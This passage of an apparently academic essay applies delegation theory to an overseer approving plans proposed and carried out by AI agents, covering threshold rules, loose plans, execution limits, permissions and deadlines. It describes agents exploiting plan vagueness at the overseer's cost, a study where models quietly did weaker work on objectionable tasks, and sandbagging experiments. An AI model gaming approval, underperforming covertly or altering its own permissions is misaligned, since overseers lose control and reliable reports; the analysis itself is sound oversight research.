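The best plan is worth 10 by face value, 9 by predicted value and 8 by guaranteed value. How much of the one-half guarantee she keeps depends on which of these values she can work out.

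### When she can predict the execution

If the director knows the plans' predicted values, she can treat the plans as atomic. The one-half guarantee in Kleinberg and Kleinberg's Theorem 4 holds for any non-negative value attached to an option, so predicted value can replace x. Setting a threshold on predicted value gives her, in expectation, at least half the best predicted value among the agent's plans. This application of the theorem does not come from the published papers, nor do the other results below on predicted, guaranteed and face value.

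The predicted values must be independent across plans, and how the agent would carry out one plan must not depend on the bar or on what else it found. A plan with a negative predicted value counts as zero, since she can always reject it.

The benchmark is lower than the original one because its overseer sees every plan and picks her favourite but still has this agent carry it out. In the table she gets 9, while an overseer who also controlled the execution would get 10. A threshold can't recover the difference, because it only chooses between plans. The larger shares in Theorem 4 are also unlikely to hold here. They require the overseer's value to be independent of the agent's, and the two are linked if the agent gains from shortcuts that reduce her value.

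Her predictions have to be right for the plans the agent proposes, which is harder than being right about its plans in general. Suppose the agent has two plans that look the same to her. For each plan, the agent is equally likely to carry it out carefully, which is worth 8 to her, or carelessly, which is worth 2. Her prediction of 5 is correct on average. But if the agent knows which is which and prefers the careless kind, it proposes a careless plan three times in four, and the average proposal is worth 3.5. Armstrong and Vickers's condition that both sides have the same information about a project at the moment of choice rules this out.

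Small prediction errors do little harm, whatever their cause. If every prediction is within δ of the truth, the median rule still gives her at least half the true benchmark, minus δ. The errors can lower the best predicted value by up to δ, which lowers her guarantee by up to δ/2. They can also make the accepted plan worth up to δ less than predicted, but she accepts a plan only half the time, so this lowers her average payoff by at most another δ/2.

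For AI agents, δ may be large. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu and colleagues found that programming agents without an explicit plan fall back on workflows learned in training, which are often incomplete and inconsistently applied. If agents also use these workflows to fill the gaps in a loose plan, the overseer has to predict behavior that the plan doesn't describe. Periodic reminders of the plan reduced violations in some cases, so the prediction also depends on how the agent is run.

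*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) measures the share of still-needed steps that agents complete when working on websites and on software faults. The share depends on the size of the plan and on how many interactions the agent has left to finish it. If a plan doesn't state that number, a director who reads it lacks information she needs to predict how much of it the agent will complete. On websites, skipping one necessary step can make later ones impossible, so a small departure may remove most of the plan's value to her.

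### When she knows only the guaranteed value

An overseer who has no basis for predicting what the agent will do during execution may still be able to work out the lowest value a plan could produce under the approved terms. If she can, she can apply the threshold to this guaranteed value, and she then secures at least half the expected value of the highest guaranteed value among the agent's plans.

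The median proof would also work here, but a threshold from *Optimal Matroid Prophets against Almighty Adversaries and Delegation* makes the argument shorter. Let G₁ to Gₙ be the guaranteed values of the n plans, with any negative value counted as zero. Let t be the threshold at which the plans' expected excesses over t add up to t, where the excess is zero whenever a plan falls short of t. Such a t always exists, because the total excess falls as t rises.

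The best guaranteed value is at most t plus the sum of all the excesses, so its average is at most 2t. We still need to show that the overseer gets at least t.

Let p be the probability that at least one plan has a guaranteed value of t or more. When one does, the agent proposes an eligible plan, and the first t of its value contributes pt to her average. She also gets a plan's excess over t when it is the only eligible one. By the same argument as in the median proof, which needs the draws to be independent, she keeps at least a share 1 − p of the total excess, or (1 − p)t. The two parts add up to at least t.

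When the agent then carries out the plan, every policy that the approved terms allow gives her at least the plan's guaranteed value, so her actual average is also at least t. The proof for atomic projects uses every step except this last one.

In general, no rule can guarantee more than half, because the agent may always choose the worst execution allowed. Each plan then behaves like an atomic project with x equal to its guaranteed value, so Kleinberg and Kleinberg's example of the rare, hugely valuable project applies.

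Counting negative values as zero makes the proof work, but it can also make the guarantee meaningless. If every plan the agent finds is as loosely worded as the first weekend move, the benchmark is zero, so guaranteeing half of it provides no protection. The director would reject every plan, including some that would have gone well.

The agent must also gain something from every eligible plan, or it may propose nothing. With execution discretion, its gain includes what it can get from the choices left to it, so terms that remove all those choices could leave it with no reason to propose.

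Independence is the assumption most likely to fail for an AI agent, because its plans may rely on the same tool or the same reading of the task. Suppose the agent has eleven plans with guaranteed values of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 1,024, if feasible. The first is always feasible. Each later plan is feasible only if the one before it is, and then only half the time. The overseer sets a minimum value, and the agent always proposes the feasible plan that meets it and is worth least to her. If the minimum is 8, she gets 8 one time in eight, for an average of 1. Every other minimum from 1 to 1,024 also gives her an average of 1, while the benchmark is 6. Each additional plan raises the benchmark by 0.5 but doesn't raise her average, so no fixed share of the benchmark is guaranteed.

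### The two-draw example with a loss in execution

In the earlier example, a hostile agent had two projects, each worth between 0 and 1 to the overseer. The median rule set θ at 0.707 and gave her 0.423. Now suppose the agent's choices during execution reduce the value of every plan to her by 0.3. The arithmetic is the same whether 0.3 is the loss she predicts or only the largest loss the terms allow.

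Every plan is worth 0.3 less, so the median of the better plan also falls by 0.3, to 0.407, and the rule accepts the same plans as before. She bears the loss only when she accepts, which is half the time, so her average falls by 0.15, to about 0.273.

That is 41% of the old benchmark of 0.667, which is below the guaranteed half. The new benchmark, 0.376, is the average value of the better plan after the loss, counted as zero when the loss exceeds the plan's worth. She gets 73% of the new benchmark. With atomic projects she got 63%, so her share has risen although she is clearly worse off, which shows that a guarantee stated as a share can hide a fall in the benchmark.

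The threshold from the shorter proof does better in this example. With atomic projects it is 0.382 and earns her 0.551, or 83% of the benchmark. That is almost as much as the best possible threshold earns, without requiring her to know what the agent wants. With the loss, the threshold is 0.225 after deducting the 0.3, and she averages 0.317, or 84% of the new benchmark.

### When she can establish neither

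Hajiaghayi and Shin give two reasons why economists may assume that the overseer can verify x. Implementing the option may expose a false claim, and a false claim may damage the agent's reputation. They add that verification is often impractical when the parties deal only once or when checking is expensive, as with a government policy. If a plan unfolds over time, the overseer learns the truth from implementation only after she has borne some of the consequences.

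Khodabakhsh, Pountourakis and Taggart (2024), in *Simple Delegated Choice*, study an overseer who can't verify value at all. She can only permit some options in advance and forbid the rest. The agent sees the x of every option and picks the permitted one with the highest y, where each option's y is its x plus a fixed bias that the overseer knows. In one example, a firm needs a piece of equipment, and the specialist who will use it knows the quality of each brand. The firm cares about quality minus price. The specialist doesn't pay and cares only about quality, so the bias towards each brand is its price.

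The options in this model are atomic, but an overseer who can neither predict nor bound an agent's execution is in a similar position. She can tell what kind of plan it is from its text, but not what it will be worth.

Khodabakhsh and colleagues use an example to show how much she can lose. There are n options, each worth almost 1 to her with probability 1/n and otherwise nothing. The agent's bias is 1 towards the first option, 2 towards the second, and so on. Neighbouring biases differ by 1, which is more than any difference in the options' value to her, so the agent always takes the highest-numbered option she permits, even when it is worthless to her. Whichever set she permits, her expected value is the same as from one option picked at random.

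With ten options, that is worth about 0.10. An overseer who saw all the values would do well whenever at least one option was good, which has probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.65. The gap is a factor of 6.5. With a hundred options, the figures are 0.63 and 0.01, a factor of 63. Khodabakhsh and colleagues describe the gap as a factor of n, the number of options, which is right in order of magnitude.

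Verification would close the gap completely in this example. If the overseer could check x, she would announce that she accepts only good options, and the agent would have to propose a good option whenever it had one. Her average would then be the full 0.65.

They prove a guarantee for a threshold on bias, where the principal permits every option whose bias is at most some amount t. For the firm buying equipment, this is a cap on price. The best threshold earns the principal at least a third of what the best permitted set would, provided that the values are independent.

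The proof splits her payoff from the best permitted set into two parts. Let u be the largest bias in that set. Since x is never negative, the agent can always get at least u, so it picks an option with bias b only if x is at least u − b. The first part of her payoff is this guaranteed minimum, u − b, and the second is any surplus above it.

A cap at u guarantees the surplus. It permits everything in the best set and possibly more, so the agent is at least as well off as before. Since the bias of its choice is still at most u, any gain must come from x, which the overseer shares.

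A second, lower cap secures at least half of the other part. If D is the average of u − b over the agent's choices from the best set, this cap is u − D/2. It could fail by admitting an option that is bad for her and draws the agent away from better ones. But if that option gives the agent at least u, then x is at least D/2, because the option's bias is at most u − D/2. If it gives the agent less than u, it can't draw the agent away from the options in the best set that the cap still permits, and those contribute at least D/2. (Khodabakhsh and colleagues use independence to reduce all outside options to one fixed option.) The best set is therefore worth at most what the first cap yields plus twice what the second yields, which is at most three times the better of the two.

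The benchmark here is the best an overseer could do by permitting and forbidding options without seeing their values, which is much weaker than the benchmark in Theorem 4. In the ten-option example it is 0.10, so the theorem here guarantees only 0.033, about 5% of what she would get by seeing every option and choosing for herself. The caps do achieve the full 0.10 in that example, but no permitted set achieves more.

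She also has to know the agent's bias towards each option, whereas the median rule didn't require her to know the agent's preferences. She can read the bias off the price list for the equipment, but there is no such list for an AI agent's plans.

The result weakens further if the agent has an outside option whose value is uncertain. An outside option is something the agent can do regardless of what she permits, and an AI agent has one if it can act without waiting for approval. A fixed outside option does not weaken the result. With an uncertain one, the best cap may yield only about 1/n of what the best permitted set yields, although Khodabakhsh and colleagues show that such cases require some options with extremely large and rare values.

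### Why a threshold on face value favours loose plans

A busy overseer who reads a plan's text is likely to judge the plan by its face value. Suppose the agent has two plans, each with a face value of 0.8. The first fixes every step and is worth 0.2 to the agent. The second leaves a choice that lets the agent gain another 0.4 but reduces the overseer's value by 0.5. Both plans clear a bar of 0.707 on face value, so the agent proposes the second and the overseer gets 0.3. If she had set a bar between 0.3 and 0.8 on guaranteed value instead, the second plan would have been excluded and she would have gotten 0.8 from the first.

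This becomes worse as the agent has more eligible plans. Suppose one plan in ten leaves room for the 0.5 loss, and the agent prefers any such plan to the others. An auditor who sampled the agent's plans at random would find an average loss of 0.05. But if the agent has ten eligible plans, at least one of them leaves room for the loss 65% of the time, and the average loss on the plan it proposes is 0.33.

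A strict bar limits the damage because it leaves the agent little choice. If the overseer applies the median rule to the face values of ten plans, the agent rarely has more than one eligible plan, and only 13% of the plans she accepts are loose, which is close to the 10% in the agent's whole stock.

This protection assumes that loose plans have the same face values as others, but vague wording can raise a plan's face value. An honest plan for the weekend move might be to "test a sample of records and keep the backup", which is worth 8 on any reading. A vaguer version, "test the copy", has a face value of 10. A director who requires a face value of at least 9 rejects the honest plan and accepts the vague one. An agent that can reword its plans therefore does better by leaving details out.

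A bar on guaranteed value instead rewards commitments, since adding them can only help a plan clear it. But an agent that can reword its plans will add only enough commitments to clear the bar. This breaks the assumption that the agent's options don't depend on the rule, and the overseer loses the value above the bar that the one-half guarantee relies on. Suppose the agent has a single plan, and with full commitments its guaranteed value would reach v or more with probability 1/v, for any v from 1 to 1,000. If the overseer sets the bar at v, the agent raises the plan's guaranteed value to exactly v whenever it can, so she averages 1 wherever in that range she sets the bar. With full commitments, the plan's guaranteed value would have averaged 7.9. The one-half guarantee therefore holds only if something other than the agent's wish to clear the bar determines the terms of each plan.

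### Relying on a well-aligned agent

A well-aligned agent would use the same discretion for the overseer's benefit. The programming agents that ran extra tests without being told to are a modest example. A threshold on guaranteed value doesn't count this benefit, so the first weekend plan would fail it even if the agent was certain to do a full test.

How much the director needs to trust the agent depends on the alternative. Suppose she thinks the agent will either test everything or do the worst that the text allows, and let q be the probability that it tests everything. The first weekend plan is then worth 12q − 2 to her, which beats the fixed plan worth 5 only if q is above 7/12, or about 58%. The version that keeps the backup is worth 8 + 2q, which is higher than 12q − 2 unless q is 1. Her trust in the agent therefore matters when the only alternative to a loose plan is worth much less,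 but it matters little when she can rule out the worst execution with a condition that sacrifices little value.

Economic theory can show what kind of knowledge would justify giving the agent discretion. He, Li and colleagues (2026) study an overseer who does not know how likely different circumstances are in *Delegation without Priors*. In their model, the agent picks a number, such as a budget. The overseer's ideal number is between 0 and 1, and only the agent knows what it is. The agent wants a number higher than hers by a fixed bias b, and her loss is the square of the difference between the chosen number and her ideal.

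She loses at most b² if she gives the agent full discretion, and at most 0.25 if she fixes the figure at 0.5 herself. He and colleagues prove that no fixed set of permitted figures has a smaller worst-case loss than the better of these two. Among fixed sets, full discretion is therefore best when b is at most 0.5, and no discretion is best when b is larger.

She can reduce the worst case by choosing the permitted set at random. When b is 0.5, she could fix the figure at 0.25 a third of the time and otherwise allow anything from 0.5 to 1. This lowers her worst expected loss from 0.25 to 0.1875. He and colleagues also work out the best random rule and show that she needs to know only an upper limit on the bias to use it, even if the true bias is smaller and varies with the circumstances.

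An upper limit on the agent's bias is enough in that model because a small bias can cause only a small loss. This may not hold for plans carried out by an AI agent. An agent whose aims differ only slightly from the director's could still delete the backup just for a tidier disk, which would leave her 10 worse off on average than keeping it.

To rely on face value, she therefore needs a limit on the loss itself. If the agent's execution never lowers a plan's value more than δ below its face value, applying the median rule to face value gives her at least half the best face value, minus δ/2. In the two-draw example with a loss of 0.3, this guarantees her 0.183, and she actually gets 0.273. For the first weekend plan, δ is 12, which is more than the plan's face value, so she is guaranteed nothing.

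The limit has to cover mistakes as well as bad intentions, since a loyal agent that fills a gap with an unsuitable habit from training harms her just as much. If she relies on past runs, they should come from plans that the agent proposed under the same bar, when it had a similar number of plans to choose from. A random sample of its plans would leave out the effect of its choice. Even suitable past runs give her only an estimate of the average loss, not the limit she needs.

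## Models in which the proposer also carries out the project

An agent that carries out its own proposals may work harder on some approved plans than on others. If it does, the overseer's choice of what to approve affects how well the work is done, even when the plan specifies everything except effort.

Suppose an agent has two projects. Success at the first is worth 10 to the overseer and 0.3 to the agent, and success at the second is worth 6 to the overseer and 0.8 to the agent. Each project takes the agent some effort, measured in the same units. The agent learns how much only after approval, and any amount between 0 and 1 is equally likely. It does the work only if success is worth at least that much to it, so it completes the first project 30% of the time and the second 80%. On average, the first is worth 3 to the overseer and the second 4.8.

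These invented figures show why face value can mislead her even when both plans are clear. She would choose the project with a face value of 10 over the one with a face value of 6, although their predicted values are 3 and 4.8. Predicted values already account for the agent's effort, so a threshold on predicted value keeps the one-half guarantee under the conditions given earlier.

Paying for success would change the overseer's choice again. If she adds a bonus of 0.7 for the first project, the agent always completes it and she keeps 9.3. The second project needs a bonus of only 0.2 but leaves her with 5.8.

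### Choice, effort and pay

Helmut Bester and Daniel Krähmer combined project choice with pay of this kind in *Delegation and Incentives* (2008). The overseer first decides how she will pay the agent and which of them will choose the project. Whoever has that choice then picks a project, and the agent decides how much effort to put into it. The overseer cannot observe effort, so she can reward only results. The agent's effort depends on both the pay and how much it likes the project.

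Bester and Krähmer find that the need to motivate effort makes delegation less attractive to the overseer, even though the agent will work harder on the project it prefers.

An invented example shows one reason to let the agent choose the project. Project A is worth 10 to the overseer and 1 to the agent, project B is worth 8 and 6, and the agent could earn 5 elsewhere. Suppose first that effort doesn't matter. If the overseer keeps the choice, she will pick A once the agent has signed up. The agent foresees this and demands a fee of 4, which leaves her with 6. If the agent chooses, it will pick B and would pay 1 for the job, which leaves her with 9. The overseer gains from handing over the choice because she can't credibly promise to pick B herself.

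Now suppose the agent would put so little effort into A that it would be worth only 5 to her. She would then pick B out of self-interest. The agent knows this and accepts the same terms as before, so she gets 9 without giving up the choice.

Bester and Krähmer's strongest result is that delegation is never optimal under limited liability, where payments to the agent can't fall below a floor, usually zero. The overseer then can't fine the agent for failure or charge it for the job.

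A simplified argument makes this plausible. An agent with no better alternative will accept any job with limited liability, because it can make no effort and lose nothing. The overseer therefore doesn't have to compensate it for a project it dislikes. Under any pay scheme that lets the agent choose the project, she could instead choose the same project herself, keep the scheme and get the same effort. She would choose a different project only if that were better for her, so keeping the choice can't make her worse off.

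This copying argument requires the overseer to know what the agent would have chosen. Ján Zábojník showed in 2002 that under limited liability, delegation can be best even when the overseer is better informed than the agent, because an agent who makes the choice needs less extra pay to work hard. An overseer who sees only one proposal also can't copy a choice from options she has never seen. But she can reproduce full delegation by committing to accept whatever the agent proposes.

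### Adding the search for information

Itoh and Morita (2023), in *Delegation and Decision Process in Organizations*, add a stage before the choice. There are two projects, and only one of them fits the circumstances. Each is equally likely to be the right one. The overseer decides at the outset who will choose between them, and she can't take that decision back. Three stages follow:

1. Information. The agent decides how hard to investigate. More effort makes it likelier that both parties receive a signal pointing to one of the projects. The signal is right with a known probability above one half.
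2. Choice. The overseer or the agent picks a project.
3. Execution. The agent learns what the work will cost it, as in the opening example, and does the work if the expected benefit covers the cost.

A project succeeds only if it fits and the agent does the work. No payment depends on the result. Let x and y be the values of success to the overseer and the agent, and let p be the probability that the project fits. The agent does the work with probability py, so the project succeeds with probability p²y and is worth p²xy to the overseer. Better information about fit helps the overseer by making both the right choice and the agent's effort more likely.

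The overseer and the agent prefer different projects. In the main model, the overseer's preference is at least as strong as the agent's, where strength is the value of the preferred project divided by the value of the other. If her preference is weaker than the agent's, as in the opening example, she chooses the agent's preferred project herself when there is no signal.

The principal should keep the choice if either the first or the third stage is fixed. If the first is fixed, so that signals arrive with a fixed probability whatever the agent does, the copying argument applies. If the third is fixed, so that execution is automatic, giving the agent the choice can make it investigate more, but Itoh and Morita prove that this gain never makes up for the projects the principal would lose.

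When the agent controls both stages, the principal can no longer reproduce the outcome of delegation. The agent decides how hard to investigate before anyone chooses a project, and its decision depends on who will choose.

Suppose x is 100 for the overseer's favourite and 1 for the agent's, y is 0.2 and 0.8 respectively, and the signal is right 82% of the time. (These figures are invented, but they satisfy the paper's conditions.) Her favourite is worth 5 to her with no signal, 13.4 after a signal in its favour and 0.65 after a signal against it. Even in the last case, switching to the other project would give her only 0.54, so if she keeps the choice, she picks her favourite whatever the signal.

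The agent then has little reason to investigate, because its findings can't change the overseer's choice and it gains little from the project she will pick. The paper's formula for the cost of investigating gives a range of costs at which the agent would find out nothing when she chooses. At the low end of that range, it would obtain a signal 94% of the time if it could choose the project itself. It would follow the signal in either direction, and the overseer would average about 6.6 instead of 5. She loses heavily when there is no signal, because the agent then picks its own favourite. But that is rare, and a signal in favour of her project makes the agent both choose it and work harder on it.

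Full control for the agent can therefore be best when three conditions hold. First, the overseer's preference must be far more lopsided than the agent's. Her ratio must exceed the cube of the agent's ratio (in the example, her ratio is 100 and the cube of the agent's is 64). Second, the signal must be good enough to change the agent's mind but not hers. Third, investigating must be easy enough that the agent does a lot of it when it has the choice, but not so easy that it would do nearly as much without the choice.

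Itoh and Morita also describe a case in which the signal is too weak to change either party's mind, but their conditions for it can't all hold at once. If the overseer sticks with her favourite when the signal is against it, the agent's favourite is worth no more to her even with the signal behind it. And her favourite with the signal against it is worth less than her favourite with no signal. So nothing the agent could learn would make its favourite worth as much to her as her own is without any investigation. (This check is not in the paper.)

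The paper's claim that disagreement about projects can make delegation more likely depends on that case. The abstract of a later version, *Delegation and Decision Process in Organizations* (Itoh and Morita, 2024), omits this claim. It also describes the overseer as only "less likely" to delegate when one stage is fixed, whereas in the earlier version she never does. In an unpublished reworking, *The Allocation of Decision Authority Revisited*, Itoh and Morita (2025) still find delegation more likely when the agent has discretion over both information and execution. They find it less likely when there is more room for compromise.

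The information stage, not payments, explains why Itoh and Morita's conclusion differs from Bester and Krähmer's. Itoh and Morita's model has no payments, but when they hold the information stage fixed, they find, like Bester and Krähmer, that the overseer should keep the choice. Itoh and Morita leave to later work the open question of whether paying for results would remove the case for full delegation when all three stages are present.

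### Whether AI agents put uneven effort into their tasks

These models apply to an AI agent only if it values success at some projects more than at others and works less on those it values less. The most direct test found no such link between preference and effort. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, had seven language models choose repeatedly between pairs of outcomes, such as lives saved in different countries. The rankings they built from each model's choices predicted 94% of further choices on average.

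Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition, in which a sponsor would fund a stated outcome if the model's entry won. Other language models judged pairs of entries without knowing which outcomes the sponsor would fund. If a model worked harder for outcomes it preferred, its entries for those outcomes should have won more often. They won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

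The models could do better work when asked. Entries written with an added instruction to make a strong effort won 76.8% of the time against entries written without it. Stakes mattered in one respect. When winning would fund a harmful cause, entries won only 40.5% of the time against entries with no sponsor (29.9% for grant abstracts). Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that the models' training had probably taught them to oppose, and they excluded outright refusals. An agent might therefore do weaker work on a task it finds objectionable without telling the overseer that it has done so.

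An earlier group of models showed more evidence of uneven effort. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) asked five models, including GPT-4o, to rate their motivation for a wide range of tasks from 0 to 100. Coding tasks tended to score high, and tasks such as counting to a billion scored low. When the models had to pick one of two tasks and do it, they tended to pick the one they had rated higher. Their motivation ratings also correlated with a language-model judge's assessment of the effort in their work, with coefficients between 0.31 and 0.44.

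The correlation is weak evidence that motivation affects effort, because the tasks differed. No model can count to a billion in one answer, so a low rating and a poor result may both come from the task itself. Nahum and colleagues also varied the framing while keeping the task the same. Telling a model that its work was pointless reliably lowered effort and quality, but encouragement, rewards and threats had mixed effects.

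Researchers have also shown models underperforming on purpose, or sandbagging. According to *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critique of research on AI deception, researchers in one early demonstration told the model to give wrong answers to questions about dangerous subjects. In another, the model was told that it would not be deployed if it got more than half its answers right. Both demonstrations show that a model can hold back when it has a reason to, though in each case the researchers supplied that reason.

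There is therefore little evidence that an AI agent will work less on an approved plan because it would have preferred another. None of these experiments had an agent propose a plan, get it approved and carry it out over hours or days. The models Zhou and Ackerman tested were also not the strongest available by autumn 2026. On present evidence, an overseer has better reason to ask explicitly for careful work than to approve a worse plan because the agent seems to like it. An agent may still be less capable at some kinds of task, and the overseer should also account for that when she predicts a plan's value.

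### Giving the plan to a different executor

The overseer could have one agent propose plans and another carry them out. The proposer then no longer gains from choices that a plan leaves open, so it has no reason to favour loose plans. In the earlier example of an agent with ten eligible plans, this would cut the average loss from 0.33 to 0.05.

The executor can still cause the full loss whenever it receives a loose plan, and its preferences may affect how hard it works. The proposer also needs to have different preferences from the executor, which is doubtful if both agents are copies of the same model.

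If one agent proposes a project and another carries it out, the proposer may investigate less. In Itoh and Morita's model, the agent investigates partly to find out whether the project will be worth the effort of carrying it out, and a proposer that will never do the work lacks that reason. This matters less if an AI agent investigates thoroughly whenever its instructions require it.

The executor may also doubt a plan it didn't choose. *An Incomplete Contract Approach to Authority in Organizations for Choice and Execution*, by Ishihara and Miura, models an overseer and an agent who each have private, imperfect information about which project is promising. When the overseer chooses using her own information, the agent is less certain that the project is worth the effort. It can therefore be best to let the party with less precise information choose.

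For example, suppose that the proposer identifies the right project 80% of the time and the executor 70%, that their errors are independent, and that the executor works only if it thinks the project is at least 65% likely to be right. If the executor chooses, it always does the work and succeeds 70% of the time. If the proposer chooses, the executor works only when its own information agrees, because otherwise it puts the chance that the project is right at 63%. Both are right 56% of the time, so the better-informed proposer produces fewer successes. (These figures are invented.)

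A separate proposer may also miss what an executor would learn by doing the work. This may be why some programming agents in the LIVEPLAN study did worse with plans written by a stronger model. The proposer can pass on its evidence with the plan, but the executor must still decide how to handle anything the proposer did not foresee.

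## Approving limits on execution instead of a list of steps

The overseer could leave the executor nothing to decide by approving a fully contingent plan, which gives an instruction for every situation that may arise. Such a plan is atomic, so the original one-half guarantee would apply to it, but its length grows quickly with the number of steps. If each step can turn out in b ways, the first step needs one instruction, the second needs b, the third needs b², and a plan of T steps needs (bᵀ − 1)/(b − 1) in all. With three possible outcomes per step, a ten-step plan needs 29,524 instructions and a twenty-step plan needs 1.7 billion. At ten seconds per instruction, an overseer would need 82 hours to read the ten-step plan.

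A short rule can sometimes replace the long table. For example, "Test every record and recopy any that fail" covers thousands of cases. But whoever writes the rule has to know in advance which features of a situation will matter, and the overseer still has to work out what the rule would do in the cases she cares about.

Instead of a list of steps, an approver can approve limits on execution and let the agent adapt within them. These limits are checkable bounds such as a budget, a deadline or a list of permitted actions. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) points out that institutions already delegate this way, by ratifying rules instead of every action. It defines a "delegation envelope" as the set of actions that meet the approved conditions. The agent acts alone inside the envelope, must ask at its boundary, and must escalate or abstain outside it.

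### What a limit removes

A limit, like any condition added to a plan, can't lower the guaranteed value as long as the plan can still be carried out. But it may rule out the best execution. In the weekend move, suppose a full test of the stock records takes ten hours of computing and a sample test takes one.

| Limits on the weekend move | Worst execution left | Best execution left |
|---|---|---|
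| None | −2 | 10 |
| Keep the backup until Friday | 8 | 10 |
| Use at most six hours of computing | −2 | 8 |
| Both | 8 | 8 |

The backup rule removes only the worst execution, while the computing limit, which looks just as prudent, rules out the full test and leaves the worst execution in place. Whether a limit helps depends on which policies it removes, so the director has to consider this for each limit.

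Even the backup rule may have a drawback that the table leaves out. Suppose that on one weekend in twenty the disk fills up, and the only way to finish the move is to delete the backup after a full test. A loyal agent would do this if it could, but the rule forces it to abandon the move, which is then worth nothing. The value of the best execution therefore falls from 10 to 9.5. The guaranteed value still rises from −2 to 7.6, so the director should probably accept the loss.

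A limit written only in the plan doesn't stop an agent from violating it. The director is better protected if she withdraws the agent's permission to delete the backup, because software outside the agent's control will then block the deletion. The agent must also be unable to change its own permissions. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system for running scientific computing jobs. Its coding agents can freely edit files in the user's project folders, but they must ask before writing anywhere else in the home directory, because such a write could alter their own permission settings.

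The director can also restore part of the one-half guarantee by attaching the same limits to every plan. The guarantee failed when the agent could choose its own commitments, but now the agent no longer decides how tight the limits are. A threshold on guaranteed value under those limits then secures at least half of the best guaranteed value under them, on the same conditions as before. This result follows from the earlier argument, not from a published theorem, and it holds only if the agent can't change a plan's worst case by rewording the parts that the limits don't cover.

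### A deadline that moves with success

The overseer has to decide how tight to make a limit, but the agent may know more than she does about whether the work will succeed. In *Dynamic Delegation of Experimentation*, Guo (2016) solves this problem for a risky project whose quality becomes clearer over time.

Suppose the director's agent can spend its computing budget on a forecasting method that already works or on a search for improvements. The existing method is worth 1 a month to each party, measured in that party's own units. If the search is a good one, it produces successes at random, 0.4 a month on average, each worth x = 5 to the director and y = 12.5 to the agent. If it is a bad one, it produces nothing. Both parties discount later gains at 10% a month. (These figures are invented, and the results below come from applying Guo's formulas to them.)

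If both parties knew whether the search was good, they would agree on what to do. They disagree about how long to keep trying without a success. Every month without one makes a good search less likely, and the odds halve about every 1.7 months. Let λ be the rate of successes in a good project and r the discount rate. The overseer wants to give up when the chance that the project is good falls to

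r / (r + (λ + r)(λx − 1)),

and the agent's stopping point is the same with y in place of x. The director would stop at 17% and the agent at 5%. Starting from an even chance, she would stop after 4.0 months and the agent after 7.5.

Guo assumes that both parties see how the agent spends the budget and whether a success arrives. The overseer can't pay the agent; she can only restrict what it does. The agent's only private information is θ, its initial estimate of the probability that the project is good. The overseer would like to use θ, since a more promising project deserves more time. But if she asked the agent for θ and then stopped the project at the point she preferred for that value, the agent would overstate θ to get a longer run.

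She could offer more elaborate schemes, such as full speed until the first success and half speed afterwards. Guo shows that for both parties any scheme comes down to two numbers. One is w₁, the discounted share of the budget that goes to the risky project if it is good, and the other is w₀, the same share if it is bad. In the example's units, the overseer's expected gain over the safe method is

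θ(λx − 1)w₁ − (1 − θ)w₀,

and the agent's is the same with y in place of x. The overseer's problem of what to allow at every moment is now a choice of which pairs (w₁, w₀) to permit, much like the permitted sets in older models of delegation.

Guo proves that the best scheme is a cutoff rule if θ's distribution meets a certain condition. An agent whose θ is at or below a cutoff θ* may follow its preferred policy, and a more optimistic agent must act as if its θ were θ*. The overseer can enforce this without learning θ. She keeps a running estimate that starts at θ*, lowers it by Bayes's rule while no success arrives, and makes the agent stop when the estimate falls to the level at which the agent itself would choose to stop.

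In practice, this is a deadline. The agent may stop earlier but may not continue past it. If every θ between 0 and 1 is equally likely, which satisfies Guo's condition here, θ* is 1/3 and the deadline is 5.8 months. One success proves that the project is good, and the agent may then continue for as long as it likes. Guo also covers projects in which a success is evidence, but not proof, that the project is good. In those projects, each success extends the deadline. For example, if a good project produces 0.4 successes a month and a bad one 0.1, each success adds about 4.6 months.

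The deadline is a compromise, because the director can't tell one agent from another. An agent that starts at 20% stops of its own accord after 4.0 months, though she would have stopped it after 0.6. An agent that starts at 90% has to stop at 5.8 months, though she would have let it continue for 9.5. Averaged over all values of θ, her discounted monthly gain over the existing method is as follows:

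| Who decides when to stop | Agent as described | Agent that would never stop |
|---|---|---|
| The director, knowing θ | 0.341 | 0.341 |
| The agent, up to the best deadline | 0.303 | 0.267 |
| The agent, with no deadline | 0.298 | 0 |
| The director, not knowing θ | 0.267 | 0.267 |

With the agent as described, most of the benefit comes from letting it use what it knows, and the deadline adds little. But if the agent would never give up, all of the benefit comes from the deadline. The director may not know which kind of agent she has, and a deadline does little harm if the agent is the kind described.

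### Why the overseer can keep to this deadline

Unlike a threshold rule, Guo's cutoff rule is time-consistent, meaning the overseer still finds it optimal to carry out the rule whatever has happened under it so far. Guo proves this under the same condition on θ.

The example shows why. As the search continues without success, the less optimistic agents stop, so those still searching must have started out fairly optimistic. After three months, only agents that began above 14% are still searching, and the average chance that their search is good is 29%. The director would stop at 17%, so she doesn't want to end the search yet. By the deadline, the average has fallen to exactly 17%, so she wants the search to stop just when the rule requires it.

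This result depends on the direction of the agent's bias. In the model, the agent wants to continue longer than the overseer does, so its decision to stop early is a credible sign that the work is going badly. According to *Delegating learning* (Escobar and Zhang, 2021), Guo also shows that the direction of the bias determines whether commitment is valuable. The result may therefore not apply to an agent that gives up too soon, a common complaint about AI agents.

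In other models, a deadline can hurt the overseer. Honryo (2026), in *Dynamic Screening with Stochastic Evidence*, studies a decision maker who evaluates an agent as evidence about it arrives at random, and finds that a deadline strictly lowers her payoff when she can't commit. An overseer who can't commit should therefore check that her problem resembles Guo's before relying on a deadline.

### When only the agent sees the evidence

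Escobar and Zhang study a case in which the overseer can't see successes for herself. She and the agent start with the same belief about whether an irreversible investment is good. If it is good, it is worth x to the overseer and y to the agent, and if it is bad, it costs each of them 1. While they wait, a signal may arrive that reveals which it is, but only the agent sees it. The agent wants to invest at once, while the overseer wants to wait for a good signal.

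If the principal invested as soon as the agent reported a good signal, the agent would report one immediately, even if it had not seen one. The best rule therefore delays investment even after a truthful report, with a shorter delay for later reports. In Escobar and Zhang's example, a good signal reported today leads to investment in five days, while one reported tomorrow leads to investment four and a half days after the report. Waiting another day to report then delays investment by only half a day, and the agent may learn in the meantime that the project is bad and avoid a loss.

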